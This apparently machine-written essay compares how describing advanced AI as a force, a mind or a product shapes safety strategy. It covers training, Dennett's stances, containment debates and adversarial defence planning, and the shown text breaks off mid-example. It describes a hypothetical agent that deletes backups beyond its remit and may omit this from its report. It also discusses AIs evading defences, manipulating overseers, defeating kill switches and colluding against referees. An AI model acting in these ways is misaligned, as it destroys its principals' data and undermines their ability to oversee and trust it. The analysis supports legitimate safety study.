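# Force of nature or mind? How the description of advanced AI shapes safety strategy

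## Three ways to describe an advanced AI system

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. The usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who describes an intellect that far exceeds human thinking "in virtually all domains of interest", as quoted in Majid Rafizadeh's *What if superintelligence were to make the world a better place?* President Donald Trump uses the word more loosely to mean AI in general, and Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* distinguishes his usage from the technical sense. Nobody has yet built a system that meets Bostrom's definition, so arguments about how to handle one rely heavily on comparisons with familiar things.

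Alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals and behavior fit what people intend or value. When that work fails, the result is misalignment. In *Instrumental Convergence and Machine Morality, in Washington and Silicon Valley*, the journalist Drew Clark defines misalignment as a system's pursuit of results its builders did not intend. His examples range from the trivial, a chatbot that stretches a conversation a few turns too long, to the serious, a system with access to money, networks or weapons that acts faster than people can supervise it.

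People who want to prevent serious harm from advanced AI disagree about what kind of thing it is, and each description suggests a safety strategy. Some compare it to a hurricane, which people can't persuade and can only prepare for, with strong walls and evacuation plans. Others compare it to a person or a nation, which people can teach, correct or bargain with. A third group distrusts both comparisons and describes AI as a product that companies make, sell and could stop making.

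### How developers make a model

An ordinary computer program follows instructions that its programmers wrote. A modern AI model is a neural network, a large mesh of simple computing units. The connections between these units vary in strength, and engineers call the strengths weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, explains that such a network acquires its abilities from data instead of hand-written instructions. When the model makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the model's performance, and it repeats this process an enormous number of times.

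Developers first collect and filter an immense number of examples from across the internet. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of these over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A language model is mostly trained to predict the next fragment of text. The resulting model has broad knowledge but no settled way of behaving, so developers continue with post-training. They train the model further on selected examples and use reinforcement learning, in which a model gets positive feedback for desirable outputs and negative feedback for undesirable ones. Sometimes the feedback reflects the preferences of human raters; in mathematics and coding it can come from checking whether the answer is correct. Developers typically alternate between training and testing until the results meet their specification.

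People make choices throughout the training of an AI system. *Alignment*, a page about a research team at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, lists the "methods, environments, and datasets" the team develops for training and an ideal "persona" it tries to give the assistant. But no one at Anthropic writes a line of code that makes Claude decline one request and grant the next. People choose the data, the objective and the tests, and then find out how the model behaves.

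Developers turn a model into what the industry calls an AI agent by adding software that gives it tools, such as a memory, a web browser or control of a computer. A user then states a goal in plain language. In a stricter sense, an agent chooses actions for their effects and would act differently if those effects changed. Experiments are needed to determine whether a given "AI agent" meets that standard.

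Researchers cannot yet settle the question by looking inside the network. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, repeats the field's truism that developers grow neural networks like a plant rather than construct them like a bridge, and accepts the usual corollary that nobody truly understands how they work. That corollary is now in dispute. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, returned to GPT-2 XL, an early language model with 307,200 artificial neurons. In 2023 he had interpreted 1.7% of them. With modern AI tools he now reckons that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. But Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind told the same newspaper that understanding part of what a neuron does is no guarantee of a complete picture, and that a harmless-looking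 neuron might do something else in combination with others. It is also unclear whether the method will scale to the largest models.

Seven weeks later, Jack Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team for this kind of research had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding the mechanisms of models. It now favours work likely to help safety within about 18 months, partly because newer models can do more of their problem-solving without writing the steps down, so people who only read the output may miss more. Lindsey also remarks that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Even a specialist who can inspect every number in the network uses a word for what minds do, though he puts it in quotation marks to show reservation.

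A person who knows all of the above can still describe the system in three ways. It looks like any other manufactured product because people chose what went into it. It looks like something with aims because training rewarded it for reaching goals. And it looks like a force of nature, such as the weather, because its makers often cannot predict what it will do.

### Force, mind and product

The force framing describes advanced AI as a natural force, to predict and withstand. Those who adopt it start by asking how strong the AI is. Stephen Wolfram's *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?* (2023) states this view clearly. Wolfram, who works on the theory of computation, holds that many processes are "computationally irreducible", meaning that the only way to learn their outcome is to run them through. He thinks much of the weather is like this and expects the same of a world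 that AIs run. He writes that such a world may bring "some strange AI analog of a hurricane or an ice age", and that all people can do is build their civilisation so that these events do not fundamentally matter. His argument holds even if no single AI is superintelligent, as long as people cannot foresee what the AIs will do.

The mind framing describes advanced AI as an agent with goals, to shape, correct or bargain with, so the first question is what it wants. *You Can't Align a Hurricane* (2026) compares a hurricane with a nation. People can track a hurricane and shelter from it, but they cannot coordinate with it. A nation can recognise a rule, respond to a reason and revise what it does, so its neighbours can make agreements with it and hold it responsible for breaking them. The essay doesn't assume goodwill and grants that agents can resist, deceive and defect, but it classes these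 as political dangers, which, unlike physical ones, leave room for negotiation and pressure. This seems least reassuring for superintelligence, since a weak country gains little from negotiating with a power that doesn't need it. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, would rather address the problem when the AI is being built. Rafizadeh reports that Hinton has proposed giving AI something like "maternal instincts", so that it values human well-being the way a mother values that of a much less capable child.

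The product framing describes advanced AI as something people make, sell and could decline to make, so it directs attention to the makers. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* complains that the more people discuss what the technology might decide to do on its own, the less they discuss what its makers are choosing to do with it now. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* compares AI to railways, cars and aviation and recommends a conventional remedy, clear government standards. It rejects the treaty to ban superintelligence that Andrea Miotti had proposed in the same magazine. People who agree that AI is a product can still disagree about whether anyone should make the next one. Alexandr Wang, who heads AI at Meta, urged his own industry in November 2026 to rethink the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable, as Common Dreams reported.

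The word "product" also obscures some risks. *AI is Like…*, a review of metaphors for AI by the legal research institute LawAI, notes that calling AI a product implies that it fits easily within product-safety rules. Those rules may miss risks that arise during development, and they deal poorly with damage to fundamental rights that is hard to classify as harm to consumers.

### Dennett's three stances

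An older approach in philosophy is to set aside the question of what kind of thing a machine is and ask how best to predict it. In *Intentional Systems*, Daniel Dennett (1971) described three methods that a person playing chess against a computer might use to work out its next move, and he called them stances.

From the physical stance, the player predicts the machine's moves from its physical state and the laws of nature. The player could in principle trace the electrical effects of each input until the machine printed its reply, but this would take far too much work, so people reserve the physical stance for breakdowns. For example, someone who doesn't know the rules of chess can still predict that a flooded computer will not play.

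From the design stance, the player predicts the machine's move from what its parts are for. Someone who knows the program can work out the move by following its instructions, without knowing what the circuits are made of. The prediction holds only if the machine works as designed.

From the intentional stance (philosophers use "intentional" for talk of beliefs and desires), the player treats the machine as a rational opponent. It has goals, such as checkmate and winning pieces, and it has information about the board and is constrained by the rules. The player works out the most rational move given all of these and expects the machine to make it. The information may include facts about the player. If the machine has stored a record of someone's weakness for exchanging knights for bishops, for example, its best move will be different. This method fails where a flaw in the program makes it play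 badly. By 1971, however, Dennett judged that the best chess computers had become too complex for even their designers to view from the design stance, which left the intentional stance as a human player's best hope. He added that anyone can refuse to adopt it, but must then accept losing to the machine.

For Dennett, the choice between stances is practical and has no intrinsically right answer, and it doesn't depend on whether the machine really has beliefs. All three stances can be applied to the same computer. The intentional stance makes sense for someone playing against it, the design stance for someone redesigning it, and the physical stance for someone repairing it.

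According to the Springer text *7.2 Dennett and the Intentional Stance*, Dennett counts a system as a believer only if predicting its behaviour reliably and in quantity requires the intentional stance. This condition addresses the worry that almost anything could count as a believer. One could predict a lectern's behaviour perfectly by saying that it wants to stay where it is, but physics does just as well, so the talk of wanting adds nothing. The condition also rules out a hurricane. Saying that it "wants" warm water captures a little about where storms grow, but a forecaster with measurements of wind and pressure will predict its behaviour far better.

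Language models are a harder case. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* argues that the intentional stance is the best available tool for explaining what they do, and cites the field's own vocabulary, such as "machine learning", as part of its evidence. The vocabulary is weak evidence, since computers also have "memory" and catch "viruses". Dennett's test supports the claim better. The physical stance is as hopeless for a language model as for the chess computer, and the design stance is weaker than it was in 1971, because developers specify an objective but don't plan what each part does. A model's statements about itself help very little. When Clark asked ChatGPT about its incentive for talking to him, it called "want" a figure of speech and then said there was "optimization pressure" behind its conversational tactics. A system that learned to talk from human writing could produce that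 answer whether or not it was true.

The stances match the framings only loosely. A stance is a method of prediction, while a framing also suggests what to do and whom to hold responsible. The question "Who made it?", for example, has little to do with prediction. People can also mix stances and framings freely. Wolfram compares AI to hurricanes, yet he expects that what people manage to predict about AIs may sound closer to psychology or social science than to exact science.

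Dennett's standard of judgement still applies to metaphors, which can be useful without being literally true. People who call AI a hurricane, for example, don't mean it literally. LawAI holds that a metaphor cannot be "wrong", only more or less suitable for some purpose. That is slightly too generous, because people draw conclusions from metaphors, and those conclusions can be wrong.

### The deleted backups

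In a hypothetical case, a company asks an AI agent to move its customer records to a new server by Monday morning. Halfway through, the server runs out of space. The agent, which has administrator rights, finds a large directory that nobody has opened for months and deletes it. The directory contained the company's backups. The agent then completes the move and reports success.

Under the force framing, this incident was a surge that the company's defences failed to hold back. The useful facts are how much the agent could access and how often such accidents happen. What it was trying to do hardly matters. So the company keeps an offline copy of its data, which the agent can't reach with any password it holds and which would protect equally well against a fire. It also cuts the agent's permissions to the minimum and rehearses restoring everything from the copy.

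Under the mind framing, the agent wanted space and took it, and investigators ask what it knew. If it didn't know that the directory held backups, it needs better information. If it knew and carried on, the developer needs to retrain it to stop and ask before it destroys anything it cannot restore. If it knew and deliberately left the deletion out of its report, the problem is worse, and the company must start checking the agent's accounts of its own work. Such indifference can come from training that rewards ordinary virtues rather than anything sinister. Common Dreams' *The Gordian Knot of AI Alignment* quotes the journalist Fareed Zakaria's warning that if you tell a machine to be persistent, "it may refuse to give up when it should".

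Under the product framing, a vendor sold an office tool that erases data without asking, and a manager gave it administrator rights. The company checks its contract and may demand compensation. A regulator may require the vendor to test for this fault before selling the next version, or to fix the tool for every customer at once. The company may also conclude that it never needed an agent for this job.

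The company can do all of this, and for lost backups it probably should. But the descriptions still lead to different expectations about the following month. Someone who thinks of the agent as a force will expect accidents at about the old rate, with less damage from each. Someone who thinks of it as a mind will watch how it responds to the new rule against deleting files, and will suspect that an agent still trying to finish by Monday may overwrite them instead. Someone who thinks of it as a product will suspect that the vendor's other customers may have lost backups too, and will call them to ask. The company can check all of these expectations against what happens.

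## The argument for governing AI as a natural force, and where the comparison fails

An offline backup would have saved the company's records in the hypothetical case whatever the agent wanted, and even if it wanted nothing at all. The argument for governing advanced AI as a natural force extends this kind of protection to superintelligence. The argument has no standard text. Wolfram supplies the hurricane image and the doubts about prediction, while other writers defend single steps and often leave nature out of it. Put together, the steps are:

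1. People cannot reliably understand a superintelligence or give it fixed values.
2. So their safety must not rest on its goodwill.
3. People already live safely with powerful things they cannot persuade, such as gravity and hurricanes.
4. So they should put their effort into structures that hold whatever its goals are.

Machdyne's short post *superalignment is a fools errand* (2025) makes almost the whole argument without comparing AI to a natural force. It reasons that people can't predict the behaviour of something more intelligent than they are, so they must treat a malevolent superintelligence and a benevolent one as equally probable. It concludes that they should accept that a malevolent one will come, and should build technological defences. If each new superintelligence did have an independent 50% chance of being benevolent, the chance that ten in a row were benevolent would be 1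 in 1,024.

But the coin toss is an assumption. Not knowing whether a bridge will fall doesn't mean it has a 50% chance of falling. The post also allows only for friends and enemies. A hurricane is neither, and the same is true of an AI that harms people as a side effect of some other aim.

### Can people understand it and fix its values?

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Vincent Conitzer argues that people would struggle even to give a superintelligence sensible instructions, a doubt about alignment that arises before the question of whether it would obey. With today's systems, he says, researchers have a decent sense of what success would look like. The comparison in his title suggests how they could lose that sense with a superintelligence. If ants could give orders to a human engineer, they might ask for more sugar near the nest, but it would not occur to them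 to ask about the dam she was planning upstream.

A second difficulty is that a stated goal can reward only things people value and still lead to disaster. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) illustrates this with two quantities, the number of meals prepared and customer satisfaction. The designers give the AI a proxy, a stand-in for what they value, that rises with both. Physical limits prevent unlimited amounts of both, and within those limits the proxy can be highest when customer satisfaction is zero.

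For example, suppose the score is 3*m* + 2*s*, where *m* is meals and *s* is satisfaction, and *m* + *s* can't exceed 100. An even split scores 250, while all meals and no satisfaction scores 300, the maximum. A weak optimiser may never get close to that maximum, but a powerful one will quickly reach it.

The paper shows that catastrophe remains possible for a wide class of alignment tests and environments, even in toy models where researchers can enforce strong guarantees. It does not show that catastrophe is likely, because calculating the odds would require the probability of each faulty proxy, which the model does not include.

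An AI's values may also change over time. Adaptive Agents' *Beyond Alignment* argues that a generally intelligent AI can reinterpret its goals whenever it meets a new situation, and that people have never agreed on a consistent set of values to give it. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) collects similar claims, including that some gap between human values and an AI's goals will always remain, and that a powerful AI could exploit it in the way corporations act legally but immorally. It also includes the claim that two perfectly aligned systems may not remain aligned.

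All this makes a good case that nobody can guarantee a superintelligence's values. But the argument for governing AI as a natural force depends on a stronger claim, that trying to shape those values makes so little difference that the effort should go elsewhere. This is plainly true of attempts to control hurricanes. Whether it is true of AI depends on how much training changes what models do, which has to be tested by experiment.

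The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), rejects the demand that people understand AI in order to align it. He argues that they already use specifications, regulations and contracts to align corporations and software they don't completely understand. He would aim for "robust reasonable compliance" rather than try to instill a love of humanity. The AI would follow its specification exactly where the specification is clear, and elsewhere do what a jury of ordinary people would find reasonable. Barak accepts that this rules out an AI version of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false and didn't report it as an attack. Compliance is an easier goal than fixed human values, but Barak admits that nobody yet knows how to make it robust when adversaries supply part of what the AI reads.

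### Safety without goodwill

The strongest step in the argument is that safety shouldn't depend on an AI's goodwill, and accepting it doesn't require pessimism about alignment. Adaptive Agents borrows the reasoning of James Madison, an architect of the American constitution, that people would need no government if they were angels. Courts, elections and the separation of powers are designed on the assumption that some people will behave badly, and they work tolerably well without anyone identifying those people in advance.

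However, Madison's reasoning supports adding structures as a second line of defence, not neglecting the first, which is goodwill. A bank locks its vault and still checks the references of the people it hires. The warning against relying on goodwill alone justifies putting the effort into structures only if work on structures improves safety more than the same amount of work on goodwill.

Some writers share these doubts about installing values, yet conclude that only goodwill can last. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that current techniques fail to formulate human values and install them in an AI, and considers when an AI might hold good values without being forced to. If moral realism is true, moral truths are objective, and any rational agent could discover them much as it discovers mathematics. Alternatively, AI might adopt the moral values that evolved in humans as part of its own view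 of the world. In either case, alignment would be voluntary, and people would have to reconsider the moral status of AIs. The paper contrasts physical laws, which nothing can break, with moral laws, which rational agents might recognise as binding. Recognition is a weak safeguard, though, because people often recognise a duty and ignore it.

The personal essay *So, AI is accelerating* also recommends teaching AI, even though it compares AI to nature. It describes an intelligence that feels to people like "a force of nature", as human intelligence must to monkeys, and predicts that every attempt to control it will fail. It therefore argues for teaching AIs what people love while they are still close to human level. The essay suggests that some human values may be attractors, places where many kinds of mind would tend to end up, so developers could aim for them without superhuman precision.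 It is meant to evoke a feeling more than to prove a case, and it doesn't establish that such attractors exist. Still, a person can believe that AI will be as overpowering as nature and not want to contain it at all. The choice between containment and teaching then depends on which would work better.

### Gravity and hurricanes need different defences

Nobody can persuade gravity or a hurricane, but the two are so different in most other respects that a safety plan modelled on one would look little like a plan modelled on the other.

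Gravity acts constantly on everything, and engineers know its strength far more precisely than they need to. A lift car with a mass of 1,000 kilograms weighs about 9,800 newtons today and will weigh the same next year. To choose the cable, an engineer calculates the heaviest load and multiplies it by a safety factor. Gravity requires no forecasts or evacuations. Once engineers have built a structure that carries its load, they only have to deal with wear.

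Hurricanes vary in strength, timing and path, and forecasters can give only a few days' warning of where one will strike. Errors about strength matter a lot because wind pressure rises with the square of wind speed. A wall must bear four times as much pressure in a 200-kilometre-an-hour wind as in a 100-kilometre-an-hour wind. A coastal town can't afford to build for every conceivable storm, so it chooses the strongest storm it will build for and accepts that a worse one may come. If a worse storm has a 1% chance of arriving in any year, the chance of at least one in 30 years is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. So the town also needs forecasts, evacuation routes, insurance and a plan for rebuilding. Much of its safety depends on resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover.

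People who think of AI as being like gravity would look for limits that bind every possible system and build on them once. For example, no AI, however clever, can send a command down a cable that doesn't exist. They would spend money on proofs and physical barriers first, and release the system only when their calculations showed it was safe. Those who compare AI to a hurricane would rely on monitoring, early warning, drills and recovery. They would release the system, expect some failures and try to keep them small. Both groups would agree that nobody can persuade the AI to behave differently, but they could still disagree about whether to switch it on.

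Each plan depends on information that is missing for superintelligence. No known law can be used to calculate the load a structure must carry, as Newton's law can for the lift, and there is no record of past superintelligences from which to estimate a 1% year. The restaurant model can show that a disastrous corner exists, but it also cannot show how often a system will end up there.

The claim that people "live safely" with such forces is also overstated. Falls kill hundreds of thousands of people every year, and hurricanes still destroy towns. Humanity copes because each loss is small relative to the whole population and the survivors learn from it. Barak makes a similar point about aviation. Modern commercial flying has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, but deaths per passenger-kilometre took 50 years to fall roughly a hundredfold. He doubts that AI will allow so much time,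 because it might make the equivalent of the leap from bicycles to spaceships in a decade. He adds that AI has no single outcome to track, such as whether the aircraft landed. The record with natural forces is therefore encouraging about AI failures that are frequent and limited, but it has little bearing on a failure that nobody survives to study.

### Can a structure ignore the AI's goals?

The argument concludes that structures should hold whatever the AI's goals are, but its own starting point raises a difficulty. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a study of legal personality, points out that licences, liability and sanctions all assume that the state can compel obedience. A true superintelligence might predict and neutralise every attempt to limit it, or manipulate the people in charge into complying. According to the study, a kill switch, which shuts a system down in an emergency, is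 a comfort only while machines remain fallible.

The gap in intelligence that makes the AI's mind hard to understand also makes its containment hard to trust. Machdyne grants that nobody can be confident of permanently containing something smarter than humans, but still recommends defences. This is consistent if the defences are meant to limit damage after containment fails. But they can then be said to work "whatever its goals are" only up to a certain level of ability, and the builder must specify that level. The offline backup, for example, works whatever the AI wants, but only if the AI can't persuade an employee to plug the drive in.

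Structures may still be the better investment. Their record with real hazards and real AI systems is more relevant to that question than any argument from definitions. Definitions can show only that a structure that doesn't depend on an AI's goals may still depend on its abilities.

### A hurricane essay with the opposite conclusion

*You Can't Align a Hurricane* (January 2026), from a project called Axionic Agency, starts from the same comparison to a storm and recommends building a different kind of AI. Another text from the project, *The Axionic Commitments* (2025), lists David McFadzean and the chatbot ChatGPT 5.2 as its authors.

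The essay uses its contrast between hurricanes and nations to argue for predicting and containing forces, and for coordinating with agents and correcting them. It calls coordinating with agents "alignment", which doesn't mean obedience, since an ally can be aligned with its neighbours and still refuse some of their requests.

The project argues that control works but becomes more brittle, more expensive and more prone to sudden failure as AI systems grow more powerful and complex. When control fails, operators have only blunt responses left, such as shutting the system down or freezing its code. If AI remains like a hurricane as its power increases, people must keep improving both their forecasts and their walls, which gets harder every year. The project therefore aims to build genuine agents instead of more sophisticated controls.

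This depends heavily on what a genuine agent is. *Axionic Agency Lab* (2025), the announcement of the project's research group, says that most work on alignment takes agency for granted. The group first asks when a system counts as an agent, and answers that it does only while certain conditions of coherence hold, including when it reflects on itself, delegates tasks or modifies itself. If those conditions fail, the system stops being well defined as an agent, rather than becoming a misaligned one. On that account, a superintelligence that rewrote itself badly could change from something like a nation into something like a hurricane, perhaps without any outward sign at the time.

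The essay is right that an agent offers a means of influence that a storm doesn't. But being able to recognise a rule doesn't give a system a motive to keep it, just as burglars know that theft is illegal and steal anyway. People facing a superintelligence would also have little to bargain with, like a weak country facing a strong one. The *Axio Archive Study* (2026), a set of summaries of the project's posts that came out of what it calls a "sub-agent study", lists related open questions about the essay, including whether superintelligent agents could become so powerful that they are effectively forces, and how anyone would distinguish real agency from an imitation that fails under adversarial pressure.

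Building real agents also has a drawback. A system that chooses its actions for their effects can take the defences into account, so a developer who follows the essay's advice may make those defences less effective in the hope that they won't be needed.

This trade may be avoidable. In *Machine god metaphors eat your brain*, the political scientist Henry Farrell considers it very unlikely that a system would effectively need strong intentionality (roughly, aims of its own) to be highly intelligent. If he is right, developers could build a highly capable system with few aims, and nobody would need to bargain with it. The essay's choice between a nation and a hurricane leaves out that option.

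### Similar policies without the metaphor

Much of what the force argument recommends can be justified without comparing AI to a natural force. Adaptive Agents calls its version robustness. It compares general-purpose AI to a stem cell, which can become almost any kind of cell and can also become a cancer. Since designers can't list in advance everything such a system might do, the essay argues that society should be able to catch, correct and survive the system's mistakes. It recommends stress tests, continuous monitoring, circuit breakers like those that halt trading in a stock-market crash, and rules about outcomes instead of inner workings. Drug regulators already work this way. They run trials, watch for side effects and withdraw a medicine if necessary.

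The essay describes AI as a "powerful tool/force", but its view of responsibility draws little on the comparison with weather. It would treat AI systems as dependents, like children, and hold their designers and operators responsible for what the systems do. It responds to the complaint that robustness is merely reactive by arguing that reacting is a fault only when it is too slow. That is a fair defence for faults that surface in a controlled trial, but not for an AI that behaves well in the trial and badly afterwards.

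Some AI safety researchers go further and regard safety as an institutional task that never ends. They argue that technical alignment would be enough only if interactions among many systems caused no catastrophe and the people in control were reliably benevolent and responsible. They compare AI to nuclear technology. Engineers have largely succeeded in making reactors and bombs do what their users want, but the danger of nuclear war remains because it doesn't come from engineering faults. Better alignment might even make AI more dangerous by speeding up its development or making it more useful to malicious people. These researchers would prioritize government capacity, transparency and preparation for disasters.

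Critics answer that alignment research can be necessary even if it isn't sufficient. Inventing high-containment laboratories was worthwhile, even though some laboratories still study dangerous viruses under inadequate precautions. One group has to invent the safe method while another persuades everyone to use it. The institutional side can reply that alignment is probably good enough already. The dispute then depends on whether future systems will be much harder to align than current ones. If they are, institutions could end up supervising systems that no one knows how to make safe.

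A more radical institutional view gives up the aim of keeping AIs under human control forever. It holds that AI coups would come more from bad incentives than from bad values, because an AI that owns nothing, not even its own labour, has something to gain from rebellion. The proposed remedy is predictable law that lets AIs make agreements and plan ahead, along with institutions flexible enough to absorb them without collapsing. Supporters acknowledge that letting AIs own their labour might slow economic growth. They have said less about how the mechanisms would work in practice, or why an AI strong enough to overthrow the courts would keep using them.

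Barak makes the boldest claim, that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence. He uses the example of North Korea, which he estimates has more than 50 nuclear bombs at least as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. He thinks a country with that arsenal might have ruled the world two centuries ago, but North Korea today is a pariah that ranks 178th in income per head. He concludes that the damage an unaligned agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's.

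Barak measures intelligence roughly by the computing power behind it, and divides that power among attackers, defenders and neutral uses such as making money. In his model, the world stays safe while *D*/*A* is greater than *r*, where *D* is the defenders' share, *A* is the attackers' share and *r* is the ratio needed with current technology. He accepts that *r* may change but expects it to stay finite, partly because very large attacks are disproportionately difficult. One of his readers objected that the number of people a single malicious person can kill seems to rise as technology advances, which would mean that *r* keeps growing.

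Barak's conclusion resembles the force argument's, since the world survives a superintelligence that nobody has persuaded. But he assumes that most of the other superintelligences are aligned, and says that if there were only one and it wanted to destroy humanity, humanity would be doomed. His defense therefore depends on alignment, unlike a town's defenses against a hurricane.

The same is true, to a lesser degree, of an essay response published by Imagining the Digital Future (2026). It proposes that AIs hold one another accountable by competing, as rival lawyers, businesses and scientists do. This approach requires the AIs to care about winning or losing, and it fails if they find it more rewarding to cooperate with each other against the referees.

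### Five differences between AI and a force of nature

Unlike gravity, every AI model exists because people paid for it and built it. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* recalls the Y2K scare, when many computers stored years as two digits and people feared they would fail in the year 2000. It argues that predictions of apocalypse made a repairable fault look beyond human control. The repair took a great deal of testing and coordination, but the causes and the people who could fix them were identifiable. For a similar reason, Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* objects to portraying technical advance as practically "an inevitable law of nature". *On Inevitability* (2026) says superintelligence is not bound to arrive, and blames the belief that it is for much of the bad argument about AI.

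The best reply from those who treat AI as a natural force is that some people have more choice than others. A small country can't decide whether a company on another continent trains a superintelligence. It has no more control over that than over the weather, so it is sensible to prepare. Everyone would be in that position once the system existed and nobody could recall it. This justifies preparation by people who have no say in whether the system is built, but it doesn't excuse those who do. Whether they could agree to stop is a separate dispute.

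Developers can also choose many of an AI's properties, which no one can do with a hurricane. Adaptive Agents observes that the body keeps only a small, heavily regulated reserve of stem cells and makes nearly everything else out of specialized cells. Developers can likewise build specialized systems, such as spam filters, which are far less likely than a general model to do something unforeseen. Defenders of the comparison can answer that designers can't reliably set the property that matters most, which is what a highly capable system will pursue. They can add that narrow systems lack the adaptability that makes people want general AI. The first point is a strong objection to plans that depend on getting the goals right, but a much weaker one to plans that limit what a system can reach, because a company can refuse an agent administrator rights without knowing what it will pursue.

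A third difference is that AI changes from one version to the next, and sometimes after release. The pull of gravity on a bridge is the same as when the engineer tested it. A test of last year's model may be a poor guide to this year's, and a future system might rewrite parts of itself between inspections. Storms also change as the climate warms, but they do so over decades, and engineers can use measurements to revise their building codes. Version changes can also help, because a developer that still controls the system can withdraw a bad version or correct the same fault in every copy, which no one can do with a storm.

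Unlike a flood, a superintelligence could study the defences against it and look for weak points, which changes the calculation of where to build them. Perhaps the best reply is to compare AI to bacteria instead. Bacteria can't be persuaded and they evolve resistance to antibiotics, yet doctors still hold them back by combining drugs and keeping some in reserve. But bacteria adapt blindly, by variation and survival after the drug has reached them, while a planning system could work out the weakness of a defence beforehand and give no sign of having done so. The comparison with bacteria therefore suits AI that stumbles on loopholes by trial and error, but underrates AI that looks for them.

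Finally, nobody knows how strong an AI can become. The heat a hurricane draws from warm water limits its winds, so an engineer can name a worst case. *So, AI is accelerating* argues that intelligence must have a ceiling too, because every exponential process eventually runs short of something and flattens into an S-curve. Even a line of geniuses, it says, has to mine ore, keep supply chains running and work with a finite amount of silicon. The hurricane in the essay is the money now going into data centres and nuclear reactors, which people can count and governments can tax.

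It is hard to dispute that AI capability has some ceiling, but anyone planning defences needs an estimate of how high it is. The essay admits that it can't supply one, and allows that the curve may flatten below true autonomy or far above human ability. Past guesses about what AI can't do have often been wrong. In 2026 an internal OpenAI language model showed that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, with an outside force applied, can break down in finite time. Farrell discusses this result but remains sceptical about godlike AI. Ordinary institutions may be strong enough if the curve flattens near human ability, but if it flattens far above, the strength of the defences may make little difference.

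## Why defences against nature differ from defences against an opponent

An AI that can study the defences against it needs different defences from a storm, even if the two would do the same damage equally often. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of communication and control in animals and machines), explained why in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) by comparing two kinds of devil. He pictured science as a game against disorder and asked which kind of devil the scientist was playing against.

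The Augustinian devil is a lack of order, named after Augustine's view that evil is only the absence of good. People may need all their ingenuity to understand it, but once they do, it doesn't change its behaviour to confuse them again. The Manichaean devil is named after a religion that regarded evil as a power in its own right. He wants to win and will use any trick to do so. He bluffs, keeps his methods secret, and changes them when someone begins to work them out.

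Wiener thought that nature was Augustinian, meaning that it does not actively work against us. A physicist can take her time without fearing that nature will discover her methods and adapt, so her best moments determine how well she does. A chess player's results depend more on his worst moments, because an alert opponent will punish a single mistake. Wiener added that the physicist's attitude works well in science but tends to make scientists easy for unprincipled people to fool in war and politics.

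A rare fault in a defence matters more against an opponent than against nature. Suppose that one door in a hundred has a broken lock. A gust of wind that pushes against one door at random will probably meet a good lock, but a burglar with time to try every door will get in.

### Two sites, one budget

In a game against nature, the result depends on one side's choice of action and on something with no stake in the result, such as the weather. The usual rule is to minimise expected loss, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. A strategic opponent observes defences and chooses its actions in response, so the probability of an attack on any one place depends on what the defender builds. A defender who faces such an opponent can use worst-case planning. She works out which response to each possible defence would hurt her most, then chooses the defence for which that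 response does the least harm.

For example, suppose that sites A and B would each lose 100 in a disaster if undefended. Each year, a storm hits A with probability 8% and B with probability 2%. The budget covers either a full wall at one site, which prevents all damage there, or half-walls at both, which each halve the damage. With a full wall at A, only B can be damaged, so the expected loss is 0.02 × 100 = 2 a year. With half-walls it is (0.08 × 50) + (0.02 × 50) = 5, so the full wall at A is better.

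Suppose that, instead of storms, the threat is an opponent that can see the walls and attacks one site with probability 10% in any year. If the full wall is at A, the opponent attacks B, and the expected loss is 0.10 × 100 = 10, the same as with no walls. With half-walls, it can do only 50 of damage whichever site it attacks, so the expected loss is 5.

| Defence | Expected yearly loss from storms | Expected yearly loss from an opponent that sees the walls |
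|---|---|---|
| No walls | 10 | 10 |
| Full wall at A | 2 | 10 |
| Full wall at B | 8 | 10 |
| Half-walls at both | 5 | 5 |

The total probability of trouble and the damage to an undefended site are the same in both cases, but the best defence differs. *Nature plays with dice* derives a similar result for many sites: the best policy against chance concentrates resources where they do the most good, while the best policy against an adversary spreads them to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites.

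Keeping the wall's location secret can substitute for spreading the defence across both sites. If the defender chose the site of the full wall by coin toss and hid the result, the opponent would run into the wall half the time, and the expected loss would again be 5. If the opponent learned the result, the expected loss would return to 10.

A defender may not know whether she faces a storm or an opponent. Let *p* be the probability that it is an opponent. The expected loss with the full wall at A is 2(1 − *p*) + 10*p*, or 2 + 8*p*, while with the half-walls it is 5 either way. The half-walls are better whenever *p* is above 37.5%, so in this example it can make sense to prepare for an opponent even if a storm is more likely. The threshold would be different with other numbers, but a developer doesn't have to settle whether an AI is an agent before defending against one. Experiments on whether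 models pursue goals are useful because they can raise or lower *p*.

Worst-case planning also makes precise the force argument's demand for structures that hold whatever the AI's goals are. The half-walls limit the expected loss to 5 whichever site the opponent would rather destroy. But a town that has to choose between two stretches of coast will usually protect the one that floods more often. Taking the hurricane comparison literally would therefore mean building the full wall at A, which is the wrong choice if the AI can look for the unprotected site.

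### Opponents that do research

An opponent may defeat a plan based on averages without seeing the defences, because it may learn something else that the defender doesn't know. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives an example with two possible attacks. Both sides believe that attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance. Without a defence, a successful attack kills a million people. The defender can cut that to 100,000 for one of the attacks, or to 200,000 for both.

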